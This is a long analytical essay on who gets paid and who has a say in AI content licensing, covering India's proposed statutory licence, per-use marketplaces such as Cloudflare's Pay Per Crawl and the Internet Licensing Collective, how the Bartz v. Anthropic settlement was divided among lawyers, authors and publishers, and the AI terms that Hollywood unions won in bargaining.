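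In December 2025, a committee of India's industry department proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, and owners could not opt out. Once developers commercialised a system, they would owe a percentage of revenue set by a government-appointed committee. A new non-profit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money and pass it to one organisation for each class of work, such as music or text, and those organisations would pay creators. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, dissented and asked for an exception that would let developers train without paying. The department took comments into early 2026, and the scheme cannot start unless Parliament amends the Copyright Act.

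Under this plan, a composer would depend on a society that the 2012 amendment has already reformed. A blogger or a regional-language poet may have no functioning society, and an organisation that has not yet located them would hold the money for their work.

Economists who defend compulsory licences mostly argue that they promote competition among developers. In ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025), Peukert argues that only a few large AI companies can afford the best data, so the law should standardise access through statutory or collective licensing. Kristelia García makes a similar case for start-ups in ProMarket's *AI Content Licensing*. Such licences would not guarantee creators a good price, since a fee low enough for a start-up is also low for OpenAI unless it rises with the developer's revenue.

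Australian ministers were reportedly considering legal protection for AI developers who paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. They were also reportedly considering extended collective licensing, which lets a society license the works of non-members unless they opt out. In an October letter, the News/Media Alliance (2026), the American publishers' trade association, and other groups objected that these measures would reverse the default and undercut voluntary deals. Large publishers have an interest in protecting those deals, but groups representing individual creators also oppose an opt-out. All 23 members of a British coalition signed their own letter, according to the Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026).

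Setting the price by law also doesn't settle how to divide the money. In the United States, cable companies pay a statutory fee to retransmit broadcasts, and a copyright board divides it among sports leagues, film studios and other claimants. A federal appeals court threw out the board's division of the 2014 to 2017 fees, as Law360's *DC Circ. Says Copyright Board Must Explain Allocations* reported.

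### Marketplaces that charge by use

Content marketplaces promise faster payment than collecting societies do, and a record of each use. Cloudflare, which sits between about a fifth of the web and its visitors, began blocking AI crawlers (programs that fetch web pages) by default in 2025 and opened a trial called Pay Per Crawl. In the trial, Cloudflare can respond to a crawler's request for a page with a price, and it sends the page only if the crawler's operator has agreed to pay. Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, announced in February 2026, lets publishers set terms for AI products and pays them according to use. ProRata, a start-up, estimates how much each source contributed to an answer from its search product and gives half the revenue to the sources.

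| Scheme | What earns a payment | Announced division |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | A page request | The publisher sets the price |
| ProRata | A source's estimated contribution to an answer | 50% to publishers |
| Perplexity | Visits, citations and tasks in its browser | 80% to publishers |
| Bria | A source's part in a business customer's answer | 50% to publishers |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Weighted use of a publisher's content | Undisclosed |

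The Perplexity terms come from Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, and the Bria terms from thehuman2ai's *Publishers launch collective AI content licensing deal with Bria* (2026). The percentages are not comparable as fees because ProRata and Perplexity run the AI product as well as the payment system, so their share also pays for computing and staff. In every row, "publisher" means the site's owner, not the person who wrote the article.

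The Internet Licensing Collective comes closest to a traditional collecting society. It began in September 2025 as the RSL Collective, named after Really Simple Licensing, a standard that adds payment terms to the file in which websites give instructions to crawlers. Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* reports that a site can offer its pages free, ask for credit, or charge per crawl or per answer, and that the founders compared the collective to the American music societies ASCAP and BMI. By November 2026 the collective had its current name and more than 3,000 media brands and other content owners. Schwartz (2026), in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*, reported that its first paying licensee was Yahoo, for the AI search tool Scout.

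Yahoo pays the RSL Collective a blanket fee tied to revenue, and the percentage rises as that revenue grows. The collective's co-founder Doug Leeds would not say how much, according to Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. His refusal is hard to reconcile with his promise, in the launch announcement, of a transparent system instead of a "black-box payment experiment". The secrecy matters more than usual because Yahoo is also one of the sellers. It was already a member when the collective launched, according to Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content*, and it helped to develop the standard, as the RSL Collective (2025) announced. Yahoo may have got a favourable price or may simply have wanted to set an example, and members who can't see the fee can't tell which.

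Other members include Reddit and Medium, which mostly license content their users wrote. Reddit owes its users no royalty, so even a fair payment under the collective's rules would stay with Reddit.

The collective also has limited power to refuse a deal. Its members can sign separate deals, which weakens any threat to withhold the whole catalogue. Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* questions whether the licence terms are enforceable and warns that collective licensing carries antitrust risk. On the day of the Yahoo launch, the consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate rests on an economic model, and no developer is known to have agreed to such a share, so it is better read as a negotiating position than as a forecast.

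### What attribution can measure

A scheme that pays by use usually takes a pool of money *P* and divides it in proportion to weighted uses:

payment to publisher *i* = *P* × *wᵢuᵢ* / Σ*wⱼuⱼ*

Here *u* is the number of recorded uses and *w* is the weight of each one. The Internet Licensing Collective considers how an AI product used the content and whether it credited the publisher. A publisher might earn less when the product checks a fact than when it displays detailed election results with a credit (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

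Weights can matter as much as the number of uses. Suppose a $1,000 pool covers 100 fact checks from one publisher, with a weight of 1, and 50 credited displays from another, with a weight of 4. The second publisher gets $667. If the committee lowers the display weight to 2, that publisher's share falls to $500. Publishers on the committee therefore have a financial interest in how it sets the weights.

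Page use is easy to count in retrieval, because the system can log each page it fetches. But a fetched page may add nothing to the answer, and a crawl fee is the same whether the developer uses the page once or a million times. Comparing an answer with possible sources measures resemblance, so it can miss an article that supplied the key fact if the answer rewords it. The developer usually keeps the logs, so publishers need a right to audit them.

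It is much harder to trace an answer to the articles used in training, because the model does not look them up when it answers and so there is no log of which ones contributed. In principle, one could retrain the model without an article and see what changes. But if two newspapers report the same election result and either report is enough for the model to learn it, removing only one changes nothing. The test therefore assigns each report a value of zero, even though the model would not learn the result if both were removed.

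A fairer method, the Shapley value from game theory, averages what an article contributes across every order in which the articles could be added. It gives each newspaper half. But it requires a result for every combination of sources, and 20 sources have more than a million combinations. Researchers use approximations for real models, and these can give different rankings. Even with a perfect calculation, a newspaper that rewrote the story would be paid as much as the one that sent a reporter to the count, because attribution can only estimate what a text contributed to a model.

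### The "Tollbooths" study and the marketplaces' reply

Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya examined this market in *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly campaign group. The report was out by early May 2026, when The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026) recorded a discussion of it. Radsch summarised it for Brookings in June in *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026).

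The report divides the market into three tiers. Large publishers sign confidential deals with developers. More than a dozen intermediaries make up the second tier, including Cloudflare, Microsoft and start-ups such as TollBit and ProRata. Local newspapers, minority-language outlets and individual journalists are mostly outside the market. Even the large publishers have gained less than they hoped. Publishers with deals once got many more clicks from AI products than those without, but by the end of 2025 that advantage had almost vanished as click-through rates fell sixfold.

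Radsch mainly argues that publishers are in a "double bind". AI answers reduce their traffic, so they need licensing income, but the companies that produce those answers increasingly run the system that pays it. Radsch says Google and Microsoft do both. Start-ups may not remain an alternative, because large technology companies can buy them, as Cloudflare did with the data marketplace Human Native in January 2026. The commentary also warns that the intermediaries' fees will be hard to change once they become normal.

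Independent evidence supports the traffic problem. Only a third of users told the Reuters Institute that they consistently click through to sources in AI search answers. The case against the intermediaries themselves is less complete. The Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* says the report draws on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups, but does not list AI developers among them. The report's sponsor also wants statutory licensing, group bargaining and compulsory disclosure of deal terms, and the findings support those policies. Brookings discloses that Google and Microsoft are donors, which makes its commentary's criticism of both companies more credible.

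Radsch points out that studies for the House of Lords and the European Parliament reached a similar diagnosis. But the Lords committee wants developers to get permission first, while the European Parliament study prefers a statutory licence, which removes the need for permission. Radsch favours a statutory system that publishers can leave to make their own deals.

At least one intermediary has accepted the criticism. Newstex, which licenses content from specialist publishers, called the findings "sobering" in *Making AI licensing work for publishers of all sizes* (2026), but it sells licensing to smaller publishers and so has reason to welcome a report that says they need it. Digiday defends marketplaces more generally, saying they could turn the new licensing standards into working transactions. Radsch grants that marketplaces give publishers better data and more control than secret deals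 do.

Cloudflare has less to gain from taking publishers' readers than Google or Microsoft, because it does not run a rival AI search service. Its blocking also lets small sites enforce a refusal, whereas bots can ignore a line of text in a crawler file. The Open Markets Institute reports that the share of AI bots bypassing voluntary restrictions rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months. But because Cloudflare can enforce refusals for a fifth of the web, it will also have great influence over the price AI companies pay for permission, and neither publishers nor their writers elect its board.

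## How the Anthropic book settlement divided its money

Most AI licences are private contracts, so outsiders can rarely trace a developer's payment to an individual author. The lawsuit *Bartz v. Anthropic* is an exception. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, and a judge must approve a settlement of this kind in open court. The public record therefore shows how much the lawyers received, how authors and publishers share the rest, and which authors get nothing.

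### How three authors came to act for everyone

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training models on the plaintiffs' books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use. He ruled that building a library from pirated copies was not fair use, at least on the evidence he had seen. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial over the piracy, so the money compensates for the downloads and is not a licence fee. Authors gained no right to keep their books out of future training.

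The case was a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. A judge defines the class and appoints its lawyers, known as class counsel. Members sign nothing and pay nothing in advance. If the judge approves a settlement, it binds every member who has not opted out by the deadline, including those who never opened the notice. This allows authors to sue together when no single author would fund a lawsuit over one book. But it also means that the lawyers' authority to represent members comes from the judge's appointment and from members not opting out.

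Members' silence is meaningful only if they knew about the case. The administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential members, and for 99.5% of the listed works, at least one notice was not returned as undeliverable. In return for the money, members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including copying for training. They kept any claims about what Claude produces and about anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

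### From $1.5 billion to one author's payment

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup stepped down, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The deductions below come from the end of her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | $101,561,111 |
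| Lawyers' expenses | $2,635,197 |
| Reserve for administration and other future costs | $18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three named plaintiffs | $45,000 |
| Left for authors and publishers | $1,377,538,692 |
| Each of 440,490 claimed works | $3,127 |
| Author's half under an equal split | $1,564 |

Some published accounts give higher expenses because the lawyers asked for $2,975,197. The judge disallowed $340,000 of that, which other law firms had contributed.

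The list of eligible works has 482,460 titles, but rights holders had claimed 440,490 of them by April 2026. Because claimants share the whole fund, each claimed work earns about $272 more than it would if rights holders had claimed every title. *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that the money already in the fund had earned nearly $25 million in interest by September. That adds about $57 per claimed work.

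After deductions of 8.2% of the fund, an author who splits equally with a publisher receives about 46% of a book's gross share, and one who owns all the rights receives about 92%. Two co-authors with a publisher would get $782 each.

### How the court cut the lawyers' bill

The two firms appointed as class counsel, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, first asked for 20% of the fund, or $300 million, including a quarter of that for three other firms that no judge had appointed. Alsup objected in *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), which he wrote days before he stopped hearing cases. Anthropic could cancel the settlement if too many class members opted out, and Alsup saw "a genuine danger" that class counsel had promised the extra firms money for using their influence with publishers and authors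 to keep opt-outs down. He had not proved this, but he ordered all the firms to disclose any fee-sharing agreements and advised his successor to pay the extra firms nothing.

Class counsel then lowered the request to 12.5%, or $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín considered even that a windfall and based the fee on the firms' hours instead. The firms reported 34,382 hours, including 11,891 they expected to work by February 2027, at rates that came to $27.1 million. She multiplied this by 3.75 to reward the firms for the result and for the risk of earning nothing, which gave $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund. The extra firms got nothing. She cut the named plaintiffs' awards from $50,000 each to $15,000, and she is holding back a tenth of the lawyers' fee until they account for the payments to class members.

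Her decision left rights holders $198 million more than the first request would have, or about $450 a work and $225 for an author with an equal split. Few authors would have hired a lawyer to fight for $225. This check on an intermediary worked because somebody else had the duty and the power to apply it. Authors who sue separately may not get the same protection. ClaimsHero is a company that recruits writers for lawsuits against AI developers. *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), from the writers' watchdog blog Writer Beware, reports that under a contract its author has seen, ClaimsHero and its partner law firms together take 35% of any recovery, plus expenses.

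### Who chose the equal split

The three named plaintiffs, all authors or their companies, originally wanted to represent only authors. Judge Alsup asked what would happen where an author had signed all the rights over to a publisher, and he then certified a single class of authors and publishers. In American law, a publisher with an exclusive licence is the legal owner of the publishing right, while the author who earns royalties is its "beneficial" owner. Class counsel therefore represented both the authors and the publishers who would divide each payment, and could not argue for one group against the other.

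Class counsel passed the question to a working group. The Authors Guild, the largest party on the writers' side, and other authors' groups took part, and the Association of American Publishers represented the publishers. At a hearing in September 2025, Alsup told class counsel he was worried that they were working out a deal with publishers behind the scenes to "force down the throat of authors", even where a contract promised the author the whole payment. He said he did not know what the contracts said.

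Two weeks later, class counsel Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser proposed an equal split that either side could reject. Their *Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Settlement* (2025) explains that trade and university press contracts commonly divide the proceeds of infringement suits this way. Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025) reports that the split was optional because nobody could review every contract.

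The Guild has more than 18,000 members, according to The Next Web's *Authors say publishers want a cut of Anthropic’s payout, the NYT reports*, but the settlement covers works by many authors who never joined. Those authors had no vote on who would bargain with the publishers for them, but they can claim a different share and upload a contract to support it. If the publisher disagrees and the two cannot settle, a court-appointed special master, Theodore Cheng, decides. Nobody can appeal his decision, and the contracts stay sealed, so authors cannot use one another's cases as a guide.

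An author who wants more than half must find an old contract and argue with a publisher that may be considering their next book. The administrator pays nothing for a work while its owners disagree. With $1,564 at stake, many authors will probably accept the default whatever their contract says.

### Textbooks, returned rights and mistaken claims

Authors who published their own books keep the whole payment, as do those whose publishers returned the rights early enough. In *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026), the Authors Guild takes the view that the rights must have come back before 10 August 2022, the later of the two download dates. A publisher that returned them afterwards may still be entitled to half, because it owned them when Anthropic copied the book.

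Education titles, meaning textbooks and professional books from specialist publishers, have no default split. In the *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Alsup accepted that contracts for these titles do not regularly provide for equal shares. Many transfer the entire copyright and do not mention infringement awards. According to the Guild, publishers then often apply the royalty rate, so an author on a 10% royalty would get $313 and the publisher $2,814. The Textbook & Academic Authors Association's *Next Steps in Bartz v Anthropic Settlement* (2026) reports that the association has heard of publishers claiming 85% to 100%.

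The royalty rate seems a poor guide to dividing a settlement payment. A publisher pays an author 10% of a textbook's sales partly because the rest has to cover editing, printing and distribution. The publisher has none of those costs on a settlement payment. Publishers have a better argument for using the royalty rate where the author transferred the whole copyright, but the author's right to royalties also makes them a beneficial owner and a member of the class.

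The "educational" label alone can cost an author more than $1,200. Amy Lupold Bair, who wrote guides to blogging and family life online, complained that her publisher wanted her to have only 10%. Wiley published two of her books in its *For Dummies* series. Wiley said that contracts determine the shares for educational titles, but did not say whether it considers *For Dummies* books educational, The Next Web reported.

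In September 2026, claimants could see one another's claims for the first time. Many authors found that publishers had claimed a share of the money for books whose rights the publishers had returned, or all of the money for books still in print. Writer Beware lists more than 20 publishers and imprints that made each kind of claim. Kensington's chief executive blamed a misunderstanding about the bulk claim form, and several publishers corrected their entries. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, told the New York Times that she didn't see "a grab by the publishers" and pointed to poor records.

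Rasenberger is probably right about most of these claims, since so many companies made the same error at once. Authors also had little reason to report mistakes in their own favour, so the list may make the errors look more one-sided than they were. Authors still had to find and correct the errors that hurt them. The mystery writer April Henry got the full payment for a 1999 novel only after her agent produced a letter showing that HarperCollins had returned the rights in 2007. Others entered the same correction several times because the website kept showing the old claim while staff checked changes by hand.

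### Whether publishers deserve half

The best argument for the equal split is that many authors had already agreed to it. The Guild says most trade contracts specify how author and publisher will share the proceeds if they cooperate in an infringement lawsuit, but The Next Web reports that most book contracts don't address a copyright settlement. Both may be right if the contracts cover lawsuits in general but not a class settlement over pirated training data. An author who signed a sharing clause has little ground for complaint, but without one the default gives the publisher half even though nobody agreed to it.

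Publishers also helped the settlement work. More than 170 of them supplied contact details, and rights holders claimed 91.3% of the listed works. Some estimates put average participation in class actions below 10%, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*. Supplying contact details might justify a fee, but not half the award. The claims rate is also weak evidence that authors approve of the split, because it counts works rather than people, and a publisher can claim thousands of works without asking the authors.

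Many authors object to an equal split with publishers, arguing that they wrote the books and that AI threatens their living more than their publishers'. Some add that their publisher earned back its advance long ago. Bloomsbury told investors that the settlement list includes 14,087 of its titles and that it expects to divide about $3,000 for each equally with the author, before costs. Writer Beware puts the publisher's half at $21.1 million, though titles that nobody claimed, or whose rights Bloomsbury had returned, would reduce that. Bloomsbury and the author would get the same amount per book, but Bloomsbury has thousands of books and can easily afford a lawyer to defend its share.

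Neither judge decided whether publishers deserved half. Alsup made sure the split stayed optional, but he called the division among owners "largely collateral" to the case against Anthropic. Martínez-Olguín approved the plan and overruled two objections, about the role of authors' agents and whether the special master would favour publishers. Judges can check a legal bill against time sheets and earlier cases, but they had no similar standard for judging hundreds of thousands of private contracts. The court's work on fees was worth $225 to the typical trade author, while the publisher's half is $1,564.

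None of this shows that publishers captured the Authors Guild. Class counsel told the court that the Guild would receive no payment for its part in the settlement. The Guild has since helped members dispute publishers' claims, and it is asking publishers to give up their share of the money for books that have not sold for ten years. But it agreed to a default that favours the side with better records, which is usually the publisher.

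### Authors whose books did not qualify

A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or an Amazon identifier and its owner had registered the copyright within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. Anthropic reportedly downloaded about seven million copies. Many were duplicates, but the registration rule also excluded many books that the company had copied in the same way.

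The rule follows from American copyright law, which allows fixed damages of $200 to $150,000 a work only for owners who registered in time. Other owners must prove what they lost. Martínez-Olguín noted that writers whose books were not listed can still sue Anthropic, but without fixed damages, a lawsuit over one book would usually cost more than the writer could recover. She also ruled that people outside the class had no standing to object to the settlement, so these writers had no say in the terms that excluded them.

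Some authors had relied on their publishers to register their copyrights. Many contracts require publishers to do this, but some never did. One author complained on social media that Bantam had failed to register three of her books but would still take half the money for the two it did register. By her estimate, the failure cost her $4,500. Authors in this position may be able to sue for breach of contract. Macmillan has offered to pay its authors what they lost, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, and the Guild hopes other publishers will do the same.

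### What members could refuse or change

Only 350 people or companies validly opted out, removing 1,802 works, or 0.4% of the list. Opting out meant giving up about $3,127 per work, shared with any co-owner, for the chance to win more in court and the risk of getting nothing. The judge rejected most late requests but allowed two, from the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who had suffered a stroke, and her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells. Esquivel and Castells are among 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement and are suing Anthropic separately.

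Members who stayed in the settlement could write to the judge, Martínez-Olguín. The court received 54 objections or comments, and she overruled every objection. Many objectors wanted more money, and she answered that a trial could have left them with none. Others wanted a say over the technology and asked for a licensing scheme, for Claude to credit its sources, for Anthropic to delete its models, or for an end to training on scanned books. She held that these requests went beyond the settlement.

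That answer was legally unsurprising, since a judge can approve or reject a settlement but cannot write new terms. Anthropic had also said that none of its commercially released models had been trained on the pirated collections, which weakened the case for deleting any of them. But the answer leaves class members with very little influence over AI. The three named plaintiffs took part in the negotiations, and everyone else could accept the result, opt out or object.

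### Appeals and payments up to December 2026

Some of the lawyers who received nothing have challenged the fee decision, as Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reported in August. By early September, Writer Beware had described three appeals. One came from the firms that had worked with publishers and another from Cowan DeBaets, which had worked with authors' groups. Cowan DeBaets does not want to change the total, so if it wins, the money should come from class counsel and not from authors. The third appeal could matter more to authors, because in it a class member challenged the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. She filed it in the wrong form and was told to refile, according to a notice on the court's docket.

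The appeals did not delay the first payments, which began in the week of 23 November (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*). The first instalment is $2,203.56 a work, about 70% of the total, so an author who splits it equally with the publisher receives about $1,102. Anthropic had until September 2027 to pay the last $450 million into the fund, but its stock market listing in November brought the deadline forward and gave it 30 days to pay (Entangled Text, 2026, *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*). Authors still in dispute with their publishers were left out of the first round and must wait until they reach an agreement or Cheng rules.

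## Unions bargaining over AI

Unlike most authors in the Anthropic settlement, union members elect the leaders who bargain for them, usually vote on the contracts, and can strike if talks fail. But unions bargain with employers, such as film studios and newspapers, which rarely train the models themselves. Unions have therefore won much more control over how employers use AI than over how developers build it.

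### What ties a union to its members

Under the American labour law rule of exclusive representation, a union that wins majority support in a group of employees represents everyone in the group, including those who voted against it. The employer must negotiate pay, hours and working conditions with the union rather than with individual workers, although Hollywood contracts set minimums that well-known performers can negotiate above. The rule gives the union power because the employer has nobody else to sign with. It also makes leaving difficult, because an actor who dislikes the union's AI terms cannot choose a different union for the same job.

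Federal law requires national unions to elect officers at least every five years. Elections restrain leaders only if a credible opponent runs, which is why researchers who study union democracy pay so much attention to organised opposition. Unions' own rules provide for ratification votes, in which members have to accept or reject a whole package. The 2026 contract of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), for example, combined a short clause on AI with at least $321 million in extra contributions to the writers' health fund, according to the WGA. A writer who wanted to reject the AI clause as too weak would have had to vote against the health money too.

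The Supreme Court established unions' duty of fair representation in 1944, after a railway union had used its exclusive authority to push Black locomotive firemen out of their jobs. A union breaches this duty if it treats someone it represents arbitrarily, discriminatorily or in bad faith. A member can sue a union that sacrifices a group it dislikes, but because later rulings gave negotiators wide discretion, a suit over a contract that is merely poor will almost certainly fail.

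A worker who thinks an employer has broken a union contract can file a grievance. If the two sides cannot settle it, the union can take it to an arbitrator, whose decision binds them both. The union normally decides which grievances go to arbitration, so a valid claim may never reach an arbitrator. Breaches involving AI are also hard to notice, because an actor cannot easily tell whether a studio has reused her scan. According to SAG-AFTRA, the American union of screen actors, voice actors and broadcasters, one contract for independent games requires employers to help the union find out how they have used a performer's replica.

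### Using AI at work

Writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Under the writers' contract, AI cannot write or rewrite a script, and its output does not count as source material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit. A studio also cannot make a writer use AI, and it must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer, according to WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*. The 2026 contract kept all of these terms. They protect the writers a studio hires but don't require it to hire any particular number, though separate rules set some staffing minimums for television.

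Actors face a more direct threat from what their contract calls "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like real people but do not copy any identifiable actor. In 2023, SAG-AFTRA won only the right to be notified of a planned synthetic and to bargain over it. Before the 2026 talks, observers expected the union to demand that studios pay a fund what a human would have earned in the role. The idea became known as the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Studio sources told TheWrap that such a payment was a non-starter (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*).

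The union accepted a looser standard, under which studios declared that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. Studios must show that the synthetic performer adds value even compared with a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to be paid and could refuse. If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages that may exceed what a human actor would have earned.

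Nobody defined "significant additional value", and the first arbitrator to hear a case may read it generously. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that the uncertainty and a process he expects to take about a month will deter studios. This is plausible for a studio with a tight shooting schedule. But a fixed fee would have sent money to a fund every time, whereas this clause pays only if the union wins a case or negotiates a payment.

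The directors' 2026 contract gives directors control over AI-generated footage and creates an employer-funded training programme, according to the DGA (2026), their guild.

### Digital replicas

A digital replica copies a particular performer's voice or appearance. The 2023 film contract required producers to get a performer's consent in a separately signed clause with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. They also had to give notice 48 hours before a scan, or at hiring if that was later. But a producer could refuse to hire anyone who declined to be scanned. SAG-AFTRA admitted this to members in its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* and argued that producers had already been doing it less openly.

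The 2025 video game agreement limited that pressure. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, for most uses a company cannot get consent for future games when it first hires a performer and must ask later. The company must also disclose whether the replica will speak profanity or racial slurs, and whether it will generate speech live, as a chatbot does.

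The game agreement also set prices. A performer earns a session fee for every 300 lines (about 3,000 words) a voice replica generates, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement*. Generating speech live costs at least 7.5 times the union's minimum rate, GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* reported. But the law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that performers and companies negotiate the price freely for replicas made outside a game the agreement covers, unless the replica generates speech live.

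The 2026 film contract closed that gap in its own field by making the daily minimum for actors the lowest price for a replica created elsewhere. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several other changes:

- A replica built from ordinary footage now has the same protection as one built from a scan.
- Studios will need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica, but only for films that start shooting from July 2027.
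- A studio that sells a replica stays responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations.
- Studios must have a business reason for requesting a scan, although they need not volunteer it.

Both newer contracts also protect the union's ability to strike by limiting when studios can use replicas of striking performers to keep productions going. Under the 2023 film terms, a producer could keep using a replica during a strike if the performer had already consented to that use. Game performers can now suspend their consent when the union strikes, and film studios cannot use a replica during a strike for work that needs consent and that the performer could have refused to do.

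### Training on past work

In 2023, no Hollywood guild won a right of consent over AI training. The Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* explained that the writers' contract only preserved the guild's right to argue that training on scripts breaks the contract or the law, and that the studios also reserved their rights. SAG-AFTRA told its members that employers must bargain over matters that affect wages, hours and working conditions but can decline to discuss others, and that AI involves both kinds.

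In 2026, both unions won the right to be notified in writing if a studio licenses scripts or performances to an outside company for AI training. On request, the studio must also meet with the union to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The directors won similar terms, according to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*.

The AI licensing clause in the WGA's contract applies only when the studio gets paid, the buyer is not an affiliate and the system is commercially available to the public. It therefore does not cover a studio that trains an internal tool on forty years of scripts, or a developer that copies films without a licence. When the clause applies, the guild can ask for money but cannot block the licence. The studio can also insist on confidentiality, so writers may never learn the price.

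Training licences are the clearest case of powerlessness in the Hollywood contracts. The guilds asked on their members' behalf, but the studios usually own the copyright and gave up very little. Writers' contractual share of a training licence (*s* in the pass-through formula) is still whatever the guild can negotiate afterwards. Notice of a licence has some value, because a union cannot demand a share of a deal it has never heard of. Journalists at TIME and News Corp were in that position.

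### How many members voted

Ratification votes produced large majorities, but turnout fell sharply in the contracts that followed the strikes.

| Film and television contract | Voted yes | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild, 2023 | 99% | 8,525 ballots |
| SAG-AFTRA, 2023 | 78.33% | 38.15% of members |
| Writers Guild, 2026 | 90.38% | 4,738 ballots |
| SAG-AFTRA, 2026 | 91.42% | 19.25% of members |

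The number of writers voting fell by 44%. The guild represents more than 10,000 screenwriters (Adamson, *April 26, 2026*, 2026), so probably fewer than half voted in 2026. Turnout at SAG-AFTRA halved (SAG-AFTRA, 2023; TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). Although the majority was larger, the share of all its eligible members who voted yes fell from about 30% to 18%.

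Low turnout may mean that members were content, since neither 2026 contract followed a strike, but it still makes the vote a weak check on the leaders. Another problem is that all 145,000 SAG-AFTRA members could vote on the 2023 film contract, though only about 60,000 worked under it (Fortune, 2023). Radio announcers could in principle have outvoted the actors whom studios might scan.

Video game performers approved their 2025 agreement by 95.04% to 4.96%, according to Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025). The agreement also included an immediate pay rise of about 15%, so the vote does not measure support for the AI terms alone.

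### The Replica Studios agreement

Some members have accused SAG-AFTRA of something closer to capture. In January 2024, the union announced a contract with Replica Studios, an Australian AI voice start-up. The contract let Replica hire union members, copy their voices and license the copies to game companies. Performers had to consent, received minimum terms and could opt out of the copy's continued use in new works. In its announcement, SAG-AFTRA described the contract as "Approved by affected members of the union’s voiceover performer community" but named none of those members.

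Well-known voice actors said that nobody had asked them about SAG-AFTRA's AI voice deal. Steve Blum, who has voiced many game characters, wrote that no one he knew of had approved it. Shelby Young wrote that she was exactly the type of member the union meant and had only just heard about it. Allegra Clark was angry that the union's leaders had signed it without a member vote while still negotiating the main video game contract, which had expired more than a year earlier. Aftermath's *SAG-AFTRA’s AI Voice Acting Deal Was A Powder Keg* reports these complaints and adds that some actors had mistaken the deal for an industry-wide one.

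The next day, the union published the full contract and answers to common questions, and it held a town hall meeting. It explained that it never holds a union-wide vote on a contract with a single employer. It argued that some members wanted the new income and that foreign and non-union companies were already offering worse terms. Sarah Elmaleh, a voice actor who chaired the union's video game bargaining unit, stressed that the contract covered only Replica and only performers who signed up.

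On this evidence, the union consulted badly but Replica had not captured it. Performers could refuse, read the terms within a day, and withdraw from new works. The critics Aftermath quoted did not accuse any officer of profiting. The claim of members' approval was still a serious mistake, because the union used it in place of a vote.

A better argument for capture concerns actors who never signed. If a game company can license a famous voice for background characters, it has less need to hire beginners for those parts. Individual consent protects the actor whose voice Replica copied, but not the beginner who loses the job. The union's leaders had to choose between these members' interests, and they also wanted a model contract to show other employers. A lawsuit over fair representation would probably have failed, because courts allow unions to weigh one group of members against another.

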